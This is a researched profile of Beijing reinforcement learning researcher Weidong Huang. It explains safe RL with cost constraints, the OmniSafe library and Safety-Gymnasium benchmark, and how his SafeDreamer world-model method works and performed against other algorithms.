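# Weidong Huang: career and research in safe reinforcement learning and humanoid robot control

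## Who is Weidong Huang, and where has he worked?

Weidong Huang is a reinforcement learning researcher in Beijing. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Huang works mostly on how to do this when some actions are dangerous or expensive. His best-known paper, *SafeDreamer* (2023), written with Ji and colleagues, combines a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions with a mathematical method for keeping harm under a limit. His 2026 papers come from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and are about humanoid robots.

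### Safe reinforcement learning, with one robot as the example

A small wheeled robot might have to cross a room to a marked spot, with obstacles in between. At every step it observes its situation, called the state, and takes an action, such as speeding up or turning left. It chooses each action using a rule called the policy, which is usually a neural network. The designer sets a reward, such as one point for each metre of progress, and training adjusts the policy to collect as many points as it can. This reward doesn't account for the obstacles, so if the fastest route clips a table leg, training will tend to produce a robot that clips it.

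Subtracting points for collisions is an obvious fix, but someone has to choose how many. At half a point per collision, the robot still scores higher by clipping an obstacle to save a metre. At a thousand points, a robot that has not yet learned to steer may score best by never moving. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on energy-efficient walking, describes the same problem in humanoid robots. A policy trained on a weighted mix of aims may save energy but walk unsteadily, or walk steadily but use far too much energy. Testing a single weight can take hours or days of training.

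Safe reinforcement learning measures progress and safety separately. The robot receives a reward for progress and a cost for unsafe behaviour, such as one unit per collision. The designer then sets a cost limit, which is the highest expected total cost a policy may have. This requires deciding how many collisions are tolerable, rather than how many metres of progress a collision is worth.

Researchers usually write this down as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with its own limit *b*. The task is to find the policy π that solves

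$$\max_{\pi} J^{R}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{C_i}(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

$$\text{where} \quad J^{R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{and} \quad J^{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c_{i,t}\right].$$

Here *r* is the reward and *c* the cost at step *t*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later events less weight. At γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as one now. Some constraints suit an average per step better than a discounted total. In ECO, Huang and colleagues give symmetrical walking as an example of a constraint that suits an average, and energy use over a period as an example of one that suits a discounted total.

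The 𝔼 in these formulas is an expected value, which weakens the guarantee quite a lot. If the limit is one collision per run, ignoring discounting, a policy that finishes nine runs without a collision and hits ten obstacles in the tenth still passes, because it averages one collision per run. A designer who wants every run to be safe has to set the limit at or near zero.

The usual tool for solving a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the multiplier. For one constraint, the problem becomes

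$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ J^{R}(\pi) - \lambda\left(J^{C}(\pi) - b\right).$$

Suppose the robot can squeeze between two chairs, which earns 10 points with an average of 4 collisions, or go round by the wall, which earns 7 points with none. The limit is an average of 1 collision. Training starts with the multiplier λ at zero, so only points count and the policy goes between the chairs. This exceeds the limit by 3, so λ rises. The chair route is now worth 10 − 3λ and the wall route 7 + λ, which are equal at λ = 0.75. Above that value the wall route scores higher, but it has fewer collisions than the limit allows, so λ falls again. The balance is a policy that goes between the chairs one time in four, averaging exactly one collision and 7.75 points. The multiplier is in effect a penalty per collision, which training derives from the limit.

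In practice, the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, and reaches only an approximate solution. It also depends on critics, which are networks that estimate future reward or cost. In the SafeDreamer paper, Huang and colleagues report that as the limit approaches zero, agents trained with Lagrangian methods often either break the limit or keep it but cannot finish the task. The paper attributes these failures to inaccurate critics.

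Their remedy relies on a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Given the robot's state and a proposed turn of the wheels, it predicts the next state and, in a safety setting, the reward and cost as well. An agent can then try actions in imagination, including ones that would hit a chair, without any real collisions. It can use the model while it acts, by comparing imagined routes before each move (online planning), or during training, by updating its policy on imagined experience. The weak point is the model's accuracy, because if the model gets the chair's position wrong, the robot may hit the chair on a route predicted to be safe.

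Researchers call learning with the help of such a model model-based, and learning directly from experience model-free. Model-free methods are simpler and avoid errors from an inaccurate model, but they tend to need far more experience. This is a problem for safety, because a robot that learns about collisions only from experience has to collide. The model-free algorithm that comes up most often in Huang's work is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience and discards older data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, a humanoid paper whose method is called LIFT, describe PPO as robust and fast when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel, but at a disadvantage when data is scarce. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline in the field, adds a multiplier to PPO.

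Zero-shot deployment means taking a policy trained in simulation and running it on a real robot without further training. Fine-tuning means giving a trained policy more training for a new setting, such as a different floor.

### From Beihang to BIGAI

Huang received a bachelor's degree from South China Normal University in 2021 and a master's degree from Beihang University in Beijing in 2024, according to his author biography in the ECO paper. The biography lists him as a research engineer at BIGAI's State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence as of early 2026, with interests in robotics, reinforcement learning and model-based planning.

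Huang's earliest paper in these records, *FedHGCDroid* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, July 2022), presents a classifier for malicious Android apps. The team built it at Beihang's Key Laboratory of Beijing Network Technology, with Huang as the last of four authors. The classifier used federated learning, in which each phone trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server, so private data stays on the phone. It combined statistical features of an app with a graph of its function calls, and detected malware with 91.3% accuracy on a public collection of apps.

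By the following year he had moved to safe RL. The first Peking University paper under his name, from May 2023, presents OmniSafe, a software framework for research in the field. The first version of *SafeDreamer* followed in July, under the title *Safe DreamerV3*, and Safety-Gymnasium, a set of test tasks for safe agents, in October. The final version of *SafeDreamer* lists him at both Beihang's School of Cyber Science and Technology and Peking University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and notes that he did the work while visiting Peking University. He therefore seems to have remained a Beihang student throughout. His biography in ECO mentions no Peking University degree, and Beihang's research portal includes *SafeDreamer*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, in Vienna in May 2024, among the university's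 own publications.

By January 2026 he was publishing from BIGAI. LIFT, which he wrote with colleagues, dates from that month and appeared at ICLR 2026. It covers training humanoid robots in simulation and then adapting them to new conditions. ECO appeared the same year in *IEEE Transactions on Automation Science and Engineering*. It applies the constrained formulation to walking, with energy use replacing collisions as one of the constrained quantities.

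### Three database entries, one researcher

The computer science bibliography dblp lists Huang as three separate people. *Weidong Huang 0006*, at Beihang, has one publication, the malware paper. As of May 2024, the entry for *Weidong Huang 0008*, at Peking University, listed OmniSafe, Safety-Gymnasium and *Safe DreamerV3*. A later listing for *Weidong Huang* of Peking University on the bibliographic site csauthors adds the ICLR version of SafeDreamer. *Weidong Huang 0011* is at BIGAI, and the csauthors page for the *Weidong Huang* at that institute lists only LIFT and ECO.

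The final SafeDreamer paper lists Huang under both Beihang and Peking University. He is probably the same Huang who co-wrote the malware paper at Beihang, because Chunhe Xia is a co-author of both papers and the unusual word "bigeast" appears in Huang's contact address in both the malware paper and an early version of SafeDreamer. The Beihang affiliation alone would not show this, since the malware paper came from a different unit of the university and Beihang could have had two people of that name.

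The link to BIGAI is about as firm. Huang's address in ECO also contains "bigeast", and according to the biography there, he left Beihang with a master's degree in 2024, the year SafeDreamer was published. Yaodong Yang, SafeDreamer's senior author, is also an author of ECO. So many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is reasonable to treat the three entries as one man.

The GitHub user hdadong, who appears to be Huang, describes himself as a Beihang graduate student working on safe and model-based reinforcement learning. OmniSafe, Safety-Gymnasium and SafeDreamer are featured at the top of his profile. The profile does not give Huang's full name, so the identification is based on those projects and on a link to an account on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, with "huang-wei-dong" in the account's address.

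Searching by name alone is risky because dblp's *Weidong Huang* page distinguishes eleven people. The others include a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, a materials scientist at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and people at Tencent AI Lab and the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing, who are easier to confuse with him. In March 2026 the page also listed two papers that dblp had not assigned to anyone. One, on estimating the poses of workers in special operations, has a Weidong Huang as first author and appeared in the same journal and year as ECO. The other, on predicting water quality, appeared in *Entropy*, as did the malware paper. Neither shares a co-author with the papers described above, and appearing in the same journal is weak evidence that the author is the same, so there is no good reason to attribute them to him. Publication or citation counts gathered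 by name could easily include such papers.

### Co-authors

Yaodong Yang is the co-author who worked on papers from both halves of Huang's research career, as corresponding author of SafeDreamer and a co-author of ECO. He is an assistant professor at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to his biography in ECO, and works on game theory, reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems. He earned his doctorate at University College London and taught at King's College London before moving to Peking University.

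Jiaming Ji, the first author of OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium, was at the same Peking University institute when SafeDreamer appeared. SafeDreamer lists him, Huang and Xia as equal contributors. Borong Zhang, also at the institute then, worked on all three projects.

Chunhe Xia was at Beihang's School of Cyber Science and Technology and is the only one of the four who published with Huang before Huang moved into reinforcement learning. Xia may have been Huang's supervisor while Huang was visiting another university, but this is a guess from the author lists.

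At BIGAI, Huang's closest collaborator appears to be Jingwen Zhang. ECO lists the two as equal contributors, and Zhang is also the corresponding author of LIFT. Zhang and Yao Su, another author of both papers, are research scientists at BIGAI with doctorates in mechanical and aerospace engineering from the University of California, Los Angeles. Their training in mechanics and control helps explain why the 2026 papers, unlike SafeDreamer, include equations of motion and motor settings alongside the learning algorithms.

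### Statements outside his papers

Huang is named as the developer and contact in *Model Card for SafeDreamer*, the page that accompanies the public release of SafeDreamer's trained models. In it, Huang announces more than 80 saved models covering 20 control tasks and hopes that the release "will encourage other research labs to open-source their checkpoints as well". Huang also warns that the models in their current form will probably not work on tasks outside their training, and that anyone with a specific use in mind will most likely have to fine-tune them. Training took roughly 50,000 hours on consumer graphics cards, with estimated emissions of 7,560 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent.

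This is a case for sharing research material, with a sensible caveat about its limits. It does not address wider questions about AI safety, such as how dangerous advanced systems may become or how governments should regulate them. The GitHub profile lists his research areas but gives no opinions. The best evidence for Huang's views is therefore in his papers, but he wrote all of them with others, so a position on safety in an introduction may not have been his own.

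## What did he help build at Peking University for testing safe agents?

Huang co-authored two tools that other researchers can use to build and test safe agents. OmniSafe is a library of training algorithms, and Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated tasks to run them on. Jiaming Ji led both projects. Huang is seventh of ten authors on the OmniSafe paper and fifth of ten on the Safety-Gymnasium paper. The OmniSafe paper lists Ji, Jiayi Zhou and Borong Zhang as core developers, and the same three share first authorship of the Safety-Gymnasium paper. Neither paper describes the other authors' contributions, so Huang's share of the work is unknown.

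### OmniSafe, a common code library

A safe RL algorithm is usually an ordinary RL algorithm with added code to handle the constraint, and small programming choices in either part can change the results a lot. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared three implementations of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that takes the cost limit into account at every policy update. On one navigation task, their own version incurred 1.10 times the permitted cost, while two older versions incurred 1.99 and 2.05 times. A new method could therefore compare better or worse with CPO depending on which implementation was used.

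A shared, maintained code base would remove much of this problem. OpenAI released a package of four safe RL algorithms in 2019, but Ji, Zhou and colleagues point out in *OmniSafe* (2024) that nobody had updated it since and that it depended on a version of the TensorFlow software that had been obsolete for years.

OmniSafe separates the learning algorithm from the code that connects it to the simulated world. A wrapper handles tasks such as rescaling actions or resetting the simulation after a run, and an adapter converts between kinds of problem. A researcher can switch from a standard CMDP to Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, by swapping the adapter and changing little other code. The library also runs several copies of the agent in parallel and combines what they learn. Training PPO-Lagrangian on a Safety-Gymnasium task takes only a few lines of code.

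*OmniSafe*, a May 2023 preprint by Ji, Zhou and colleagues, lists 33 algorithms. Thirteen are on-policy, like PPO. Three are off-policy and can reuse old experience, seven are model-based, and four are offline, learning from a fixed dataset without acting. The other six change the problem itself, for instance by ending a run once the agent has used up its safety budget.

To check OmniSafe's code, Ji and colleagues compared its ordinary algorithms, which have no constraints, with the same algorithms in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. OmniSafe's PPO earned the highest average reward on four of six locomotion tasks but was well behind on the other two. With a simulated half-cheetah, it earned 3,507, against 6,299 for Tianshou and 5,075 for Stable-Baselines3. The basic algorithms therefore work, but the three libraries can give quite different results. This comparison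 did not cover the code that handles constraints. To test that code, the team ran the safe algorithms on existing benchmarks and reports results consistent with the original papers. According to OmniSafe's documentation, every code change also goes through automated checks and needs approval from at least two reviewers.

### Safety-Gymnasium, a set of test tasks

Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained RL as the standard way to formulate safety and supplied 18 test environments that keep reward and cost separate. Safety Gym had three robots and three tasks. It connected to the physics simulator MuJoCo through mujoco-py, whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021.

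Ji and colleagues connected the tasks directly to MuJoCo, which made installation easier and doubled image rendering speed on an ordinary processor. They also fixed a simulated distance sensor that missed low-lying objects. Their larger change was to the range of robots and tasks.

The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and the new Racecar steers like a real car. Doggo and the new Ant walk on four legs, which makes them much harder to control. In the Goal task the robot drives to one target position after another, in Button it presses a series of highlighted buttons, and in Push it moves a box to a target. In Circle it earns reward for moving around a circle that is partly out of bounds. In Run it crosses the map, and in Velocity it earns reward for moving fast but has a speed limit.

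Most of the danger comes from objects. Hazards are areas on the floor that the robot can enter but should not. Vases are fragile and movable, pillars are large and fixed, and "gremlins" move around by themselves. Many tasks have three levels. Level 0 has no safety constraints, so a researcher can check that an agent can do the task. Levels 1 and 2 add obstacles.

Some tasks give agents only camera images as they move around a construction site, avoiding restricted areas and fuel drums, or drive on a racetrack. In some multi-agent tasks, each agent controls part of one body, such as two legs of an ant, and the agents share a reward but have separate costs. In others, according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, robots look for targets of their own colour while avoiding each other. In another set of tasks, two robotic hands pass a ball, with a cost whenever a forefinger joint bends beyond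 a reduced range.

Ji and colleagues criticised Safety Gym for recording cost only as 0 or 1 at each step, since knocking a vase hard is worse than brushing against it. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* documentation page gives a formula in which the cost of a hazard grows as the robot nears its centre. But the default setting in Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* still converts all costs to 0 or 1 per step. Users can change this setting, so the costs reported in two papers on the same task may have been calculated differently.

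### One run of SafetyPointGoal1

SafetyPointGoal1 puts the Point robot in the Goal task at level 1. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the simulator places the robot, a goal, eight hazards and one vase at random in a square three units wide. A run lasts 1,000 steps.

At each step the robot receives 60 numbers but no map. Twelve of the numbers describe its own motion and orientation. The other 48 come from a simulated lidar, a sensor that detects nearby objects. It gives separate readings for goals, hazards and vases in each of 16 directions. A reading of 0 means there is nothing within three units, and the reading rises towards 1 as an object gets closer, so a hazard 0.3 units away produces 0.9.

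The policy answers with two numbers between −1 and 1, one for driving forwards or backwards and one for turning. The simulator moves the robot and calculates the reward

$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}}) + R_{\text{goal}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}],$$

where *D* is the distance to the goal before and after the move, β scales the reward for progress, and *R*<sub>goal</sub> is a bonus for arriving. Reaching the goal does not end the run. The goal moves somewhere else, the hazards stay where they are, and the robot sets off again.

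Suppose a hazard lies on the straight line to the goal and driving through it takes ten steps. The robot earns the usual reward for progress on all ten, since hazards aren't solid and don't slow it down, but it also incurs a cost of 10. Driving around the hazard incurs no cost but takes longer, which leaves less time to reach further goals. Ji and colleagues used a cost limit of 25, so a policy may spend an average of 25 steps out of 1,000 inside hazards.

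### What the 2023 benchmark found

Along with the tasks, Ji and colleagues released SafePO, a smaller library of 16 algorithms, and used it for their experiments. OmniSafe's developers ran many of the same algorithms with their own code and published the scores in *On-Policy Algorithms*. The table gives average reward and cost per run on SafetyPointGoal1, with a cost limit of 25. TRPO, or Trust Region Policy Optimization, is an older algorithm related to PPO that limits how much each update can change the policy.

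| Algorithm | Reward (SafePO) | Cost (SafePO) | Reward (OmniSafe) | Cost (OmniSafe) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, no constraint | 26.32 | 48.20 | 25.44 | 55.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.46 | 37.62 | 12.96 | 25.80 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 | 18.51 | 22.98 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | 20.46 | 28.84 |

In the SafePO runs, PPO-Lagrangian earned less than half of PPO's reward and still exceeded the cost limit by 50%. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit and earned far more than PPO-Lagrangian, so the multiplier alone can't explain PPO-Lagrangian's poor result. In OmniSafe, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was only just over the limit of 25, but the standard deviation was about 35, so some runs must have gone well over the limit.

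The trade-off between reward and safety was clearer on the Velocity tasks, which have no random obstacles. PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO. I wouldn't call the lower reward a failure, because the reward is largely for speed, and a robot has to give up some speed to obey a speed limit. There were exceptions, such as TRPO-Lagrangian's humanoid, whose average cost of 59.85 was more than twice the limit.

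Across the 20 navigation tasks at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on 14, but on six of those it earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward. In the Goal task with the four-legged Doggo, it had a cost of zero and a reward of 2.00, against 43.10 for PPO. A robot that barely makes progress has few chances to enter a hazard. Level 2 was harder. In the Goal task with Car, PPO earned a reward of 31.59 at a cost of 215.74, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.59 at a cost of 16.81.

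Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lagrangian swung between very safe and very unsafe behaviour more than CPO did during training. The multiplier responds to past costs. If it changes too fast, the policy overshoots in both directions, and if it changes too slowly, unsafe behaviour persists. A variant that adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard feedback method that also uses past errors and the current trend, spent less time in the most unsafe range. On SafetyPointGoal1, it reduced the cost to 26.31, but the reward also fell to 8.15.

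These scores are all for model-free algorithms published between 2015 and 2022. They are best read as the baseline that methods such as SafeDreamer were designed to improve on.

### What a simulated benchmark can show about safety

A benchmark like this is good for comparing algorithms under the same conditions and for finding failures. If an agent cannot keep within a limit when the simulator detects every violation perfectly, there is little reason to trust it in a real building. Success is weaker evidence, because the designer decides what counts as a violation. In SafetyPointGoal1, for example, the robot can hit a vase, but this doesn't count as a violation at level 1, so a policy that does it can still get a perfect safety score.

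Ray and colleagues discussed the general form of this objection in 2019. Designers of advanced AI systems already struggle to write a reward that captures what they want, and critics argued that constrained RL just moves the problem if designers must also write a cost function. Ray and colleagues replied that agents can learn costs from human feedback, as they can rewards, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. I find the second point persuasive for simple physical harms. But their reply still requires someone to supply the missing information, which the standard Safety-Gymnasium tasks provide ready-made.

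Later work has addressed this gap. *TraCeS* (2025), a paper on learning from sparse safety feedback, notes that researchers typically assume a known cost function or take the costs from the simulator. The aggregator Wizwand's list of scores, *Navigation on Safety Gymnasium Goal (test)*, includes March 2026 results for several methods that appear to learn the cost. With a cost limit of 20, one of these methods, PbCRL, earned a reward of 23.41 at a true cost of 18.5, while PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true cost, earned 23.5 at 20.7. Another method, RLSF, earned only 5.78. So learning the cost can work in these tasks, at least when the hidden rule is simple.

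A policy can also have a low average cost and still collide often. In results dated May 2026 in Wizwand's *Safe Navigation on Safety Gymnasium*, a trained PPO-Lagrangian policy reached its goal in 98.3% of runs. Its average cost was 23.1, below the usual limit of 25, but its collision rate was 51.7%. A controller that used only control barrier functions, mathematical rules that block actions leading towards an unsafe area, succeeded in 95% of runs and had a collision rate of 5%. The samples are small, at 60 and 20 runs, and Wizwand gives little detail about the set-up, so I'd treat this more as a warning about using average cost to measure safety than as a ranking of methods.

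The main results tables also score agents after training. OmniSafe's agents trained for ten million steps, and an agent that hit obstacles throughout training gets the same final score as one that learned carefully. Those collisions are harmless in simulation but not on a real robot, so Ray and colleagues had recommended measuring cost over the whole of training. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not fully cover safety around people and that its results may not transfer to complex real-world settings. They left tests on physical robots to future work.

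### Use and maintenance since 2023

Researchers still use the tasks, as the 2026 scores show, and PPO-Lagrangian is still a common baseline. PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group, hosts both tools on GitHub, where OmniSafe had about 1,100 stars (users' bookmarks) and Safety-Gymnasium had 571 in July 2026. Stars measure interest over the years, so they are weak evidence of current use.

Development has slowed. OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, dates the last change to OmniSafe to 17 March 2025 and rated its maintenance "stale" in June 2026. Safety-Gymnasium was updated more recently, on 4 December 2025, according to a copy of a GitHub listing on backiee.wasmer.app. The slowdown doesn't make either tool unusable, but OmniSafe in particular now risks gradually becoming outdated, the same problem that made its developers want to replace OpenAI's package.

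## How does SafeDreamer work, and how well did it do?

On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, PPO-Lagrangian often gave up much of its reward to stay within a cost limit of 25 per run, and sometimes exceeded the limit anyway. With SafeDreamer, Huang and colleagues aimed for almost no cost, mostly with camera images as the only input. Their method uses a world model either to check actions for danger before taking them or to learn safe behaviour from simulated experience. In 2024 it had very low costs and good rewards on the tasks they chose, but newer methods have beaten it on many of them.

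### Why a limit near zero is hard

The robot starts each of these tasks in a safe spot, so it could achieve a cost of zero by staying still. Earlier algorithms still needed a lot of training to reach zero cost, and on some tasks they never did. One reason is that errors in the critic's cost estimates matter more when the limit is low. An error of 3 is small compared with a limit of 25 but exceeds a limit of 2.

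Images make this harder because a camera, unlike the simulated lidar, shows only part of the scene. The agent has to work out distances from pixels and remember hazards that have moved out of view. LAMBDA, which Yarden As and colleagues published in 2022, was one of the main earlier methods for images. It extends the first version of the Dreamer algorithm, allows for uncertainty about the world model, and penalises cost with a Lagrangian method.

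Planning ahead can help, but long plans take a lot of computation. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead may pick a route that is safe at first but leads into a hazard later.

### What SafeDreamer adds to DreamerV3

SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, a general-purpose model-based algorithm from 2023 that maximises reward and does not account for safety costs. DreamerV3 compresses each image into a code and combines it with a memory of earlier images to form a state. It predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Other networks reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the state, which forces the state to contain useful information about the scene.

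Huang and colleagues added two networks. A cost model predicts the cost at a single step, and a cost critic estimates the long-run cost from a given state onwards. The algorithm combines them by working backwards from the end of an imagined sequence of *H* steps:

$$\hat{C}_t = c_t + \gamma\left[(1-\kappa)\,V_C(s_{t+1}) + \kappa\,\hat{C}_{t+1}\right], \qquad \hat{C}_H = V_C(s_H).$$

Here *c* is the cost model's prediction, *V<sub>C</sub>* is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount factor. The weight κ, set at 0.95, determines how much the result depends on the predicted steps rather than on the critic. The critic covers everything after step *H*, so the estimate can include a hazard that the imagined sequence doesn't reach.

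All of these networks learn from stored experience, which begins with data from a random policy. The three versions of SafeDreamer differ in how they use the networks to choose actions.

### OSRP: planning before every action

The first version, online safety-reward planning (OSRP), searches for a good sequence of actions each time the robot has to act:

1. The planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a bell-curve distribution. On tasks with sensor input, it adds a few from a policy trained only for reward, which speeds up the search.
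2. The world model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence.
3. The planner keeps the sequences whose predicted cost meets the limit.
4. It ranks these by predicted reward and refits the distribution to the best ones.
5. After six rounds, it draws a sequence from the final distribution, and the robot executes only the first action. The search then starts again from the new situation.

The cost limit *b* applies to a whole run of *L* steps, but the planner looks only *H* steps ahead. It therefore scales up the predicted cost, $J^{C,H}$, as if the rest of the run would be equally dangerous:

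$$\frac{J^{C,H}}{H} \times L < b.$$

For example, if *H* = 15, *L* = 1,000 and *b* = 2, the cut-off is a predicted cost of 0.03. A sequence with a predicted cost of 0.06 fails because it scales to 4, while one with 0.015 scales to 1 and passes. If the prediction is an accurate average, the planner rejects a sequence with more than about a 3% chance of one unit of cost.

The team set the cost limit at 2 on the image tasks because the cost model may predict a tiny positive cost even when the robot is completely safe, and then no sequence would pass a limit of zero. On the sensor tasks, they calculated cost from the reconstructed sensor readings instead, so they could set the limit at zero.

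If too few sequences pass, the planner ignores reward and ranks all of them by predicted cost, lowest first. This moves the search towards safer actions, so more sequences may pass in the next round. The robot still has to act after the sixth round, even if every option looks dangerous. The planner also draws a new final sequence without testing it, so the test makes dangerous actions less likely but can't rule them out.

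### OSRP-Lag and BSRP-Lag

OSRP can miss a hazard more than 15 steps away. To account for such hazards, OSRP-Lag scores each sequence that passes as its reward minus λ times its long-run cost, which includes the critic's estimate, and ranks the sequences by score. A PID controller adjusts λ according to the costs of actual runs, up to a maximum of 0.1. Suppose one route has a predicted reward of 10 and a long-run cost of 20, and another has a reward of 9 and a cost of 2. OSRP would choose the first. With λ at 0.1, the routes score 8 and 8.8, so OSRP-Lag would choose the second.

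Simulating hundreds of sequences before each action takes time, which a robot may not have. BSRP-Lag, where BSRP stands for background safety-reward planning, runs its simulations during training instead. It starts from stored observations, predicts the next 15 steps, and updates the policy to increase reward and reduce cost. The trained policy then chooses each action without a search.

BSRP-Lag uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the usual penalty. With Δ as the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty while the constraint is active is

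$$\lambda\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2,$$

and λ then changes by μΔ. The squared term makes large violations especially expensive, and μ never decreases during training.

### The 2024 results

The main experiments covered five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with image input. The Point robot did the Goal task at levels 1 and 2 and the Push and Button tasks at level 1, and the Car robot did the Goal task at level 1. Huang and colleagues also ran the two level 1 Goal tasks with sensor input. They trained each method five times, compared the results with image input after two million steps, and scored agents over ten runs of 1,000 steps.

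On the image tasks, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and incurred 94.3% less cost. It also matched the reward of unconstrained DreamerV3 in PointGoal1 and PointPush1 while keeping cost close to zero. Safe SLAC, another model-based method for images, could not reduce its cost below a certain level. On the sensor tasks, SafeDreamer had higher rewards and lower costs than PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and other methods.

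These comparisons used a much stricter limit than usual. The team lowered LAMBDA's limit from 25 to 2 and also ran the model-free methods at 2. This is a fair test of which method works with a limit near zero, but it doesn't show how the methods compare at 25.

Another baseline, a planner that used the true simulator as its model, still struggled to stay safe in PointButton1, where obstacles move. The paper attributes this to the lack of a cost critic, without which the planner could not account for anything beyond its 15 steps. The planner also compared only 150 sequences, to save computation, which may have contributed.

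No version of SafeDreamer was best on every task. OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag in PointButton1, perhaps because replanning helps when obstacles move. In PointPush1, the best technique is to wedge the robot's front into a gap in the box and push quickly. BSRP-Lag learned this, but the two planning versions had difficulty finding it. In PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP.

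The team also changed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the training signal for reconstructing images, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. Giving the model a larger state reduced cost further. Both results suggest SafeDreamer's safety depends heavily on how well the world model represents the scene. It also seemed to help to give unsafe events more weight when training the cost model, because they are rare in the data. Lower cost limits brought cost closer to zero but tended to reduce reward.

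An appendix reports three driving tests of BSRP-Lag:

- In MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, the car reached its destination in all ten tests, with an average cost of 2.2. PPO with a penalty for unsafe driving arrived 72% of the time at a cost of 14.1. SafeDreamer's car learned to stop for dense traffic and continue when it cleared. Training and testing used the same road, so this doesn't show that it could drive on a new one.
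- In Car-Racing, where skidding counts as a cost, SafeDreamer reduced cost from DreamerV3's 580.1 to 0.04 and lost less than 2% of the reward.
- In FormulaOne, a racetrack with barriers, it reduced cost from 56.36 to 0.43 but earned 21% less reward.

### Nearly zero cost is not a guarantee

"Nearly zero cost" describes the average cost of trained agents in a small number of test runs. Ten runs could easily miss a rare collision. There is also no mathematical proof that SafeDreamer's agents will stay within the limit.

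Huang and colleagues write that their agents behaved safely from the beginning of training, but the random policy that collects the first data has no protection from hazards. Later measurements suggest that the agents had many unsafe interactions. In CarGoal1 with sensor input, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, recorded a final cost of zero for SafeDreamer but an average cost of 0.0127 per step over five million steps of training, or about 63,500 in total. Training was still much safer than with an unconstrained algorithm, which incurred more than four times that cost.

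*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lists SafeDreamer among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning. The ActSafe algorithm trains several world models and treats disagreement between them as a sign of danger. An idealised version provably stays within its safety limit throughout training with high probability, if it starts with at least one safe policy and the environment meets certain mathematical conditions. The version for images has no such guarantee and may be unsafe during its 200,000-step warm-up.

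Another approach trains the policy without real interaction. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports no unsafe states for methods that trained only inside a learned simulator. An agent that learned by driving in the environment itself spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. SafeDreamer falls between these two, because its policy can learn from imagined experience but the agent still collects new data by acting in the environment.

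### Stated limits and proposals

The main limitation Huang and colleagues acknowledge is that SafeDreamer trains a new model for every task, which takes substantial resources. They suggest training a world model on recorded data from many tasks, then testing whether it helps an agent learn a new task safely. The released models could be a starting point for this work, although Huang notes in the model card that training ended for a few while they were still improving. Huang and colleagues also propose using world models in real robots that have to obey several constraints.

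The paper's last proposal is to make language models safer by treating them as world models and applying constrained optimisation. The proposal is one sentence long, with no method or experiment. The paper cites earlier work that trains language models with separate measures of helpfulness and harm, so the constrained optimisation part already had some support. The paper leaves open how a language model would serve as the world model.

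### How it compares with later methods

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended SafeDreamer with information available only during training. Its first author is Dongchi Huang, not Weidong Huang, but Chunhe Xia co-authored both papers. The simulator records where every hazard is, even when the robot's camera can't see it. PIGDreamer gives this information to the critics and to a second world model, and trains the ordinary world model to infer as much of it as possible from images, so that the finished agent needs only its camera.

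On three tasks from another benchmark, Guard, PIGDreamer had an average reward of 10.68, against 4.52 for SafeDreamer. Their average costs were similar, at 4.59 and 4.24, but PIGDreamer took 28% longer to train. Both methods failed on the task with a humanoid robot, where they earned little reward and had costs above 10. In PointButton1, PIGDreamer's extra information gave no improvement over SafeDreamer.

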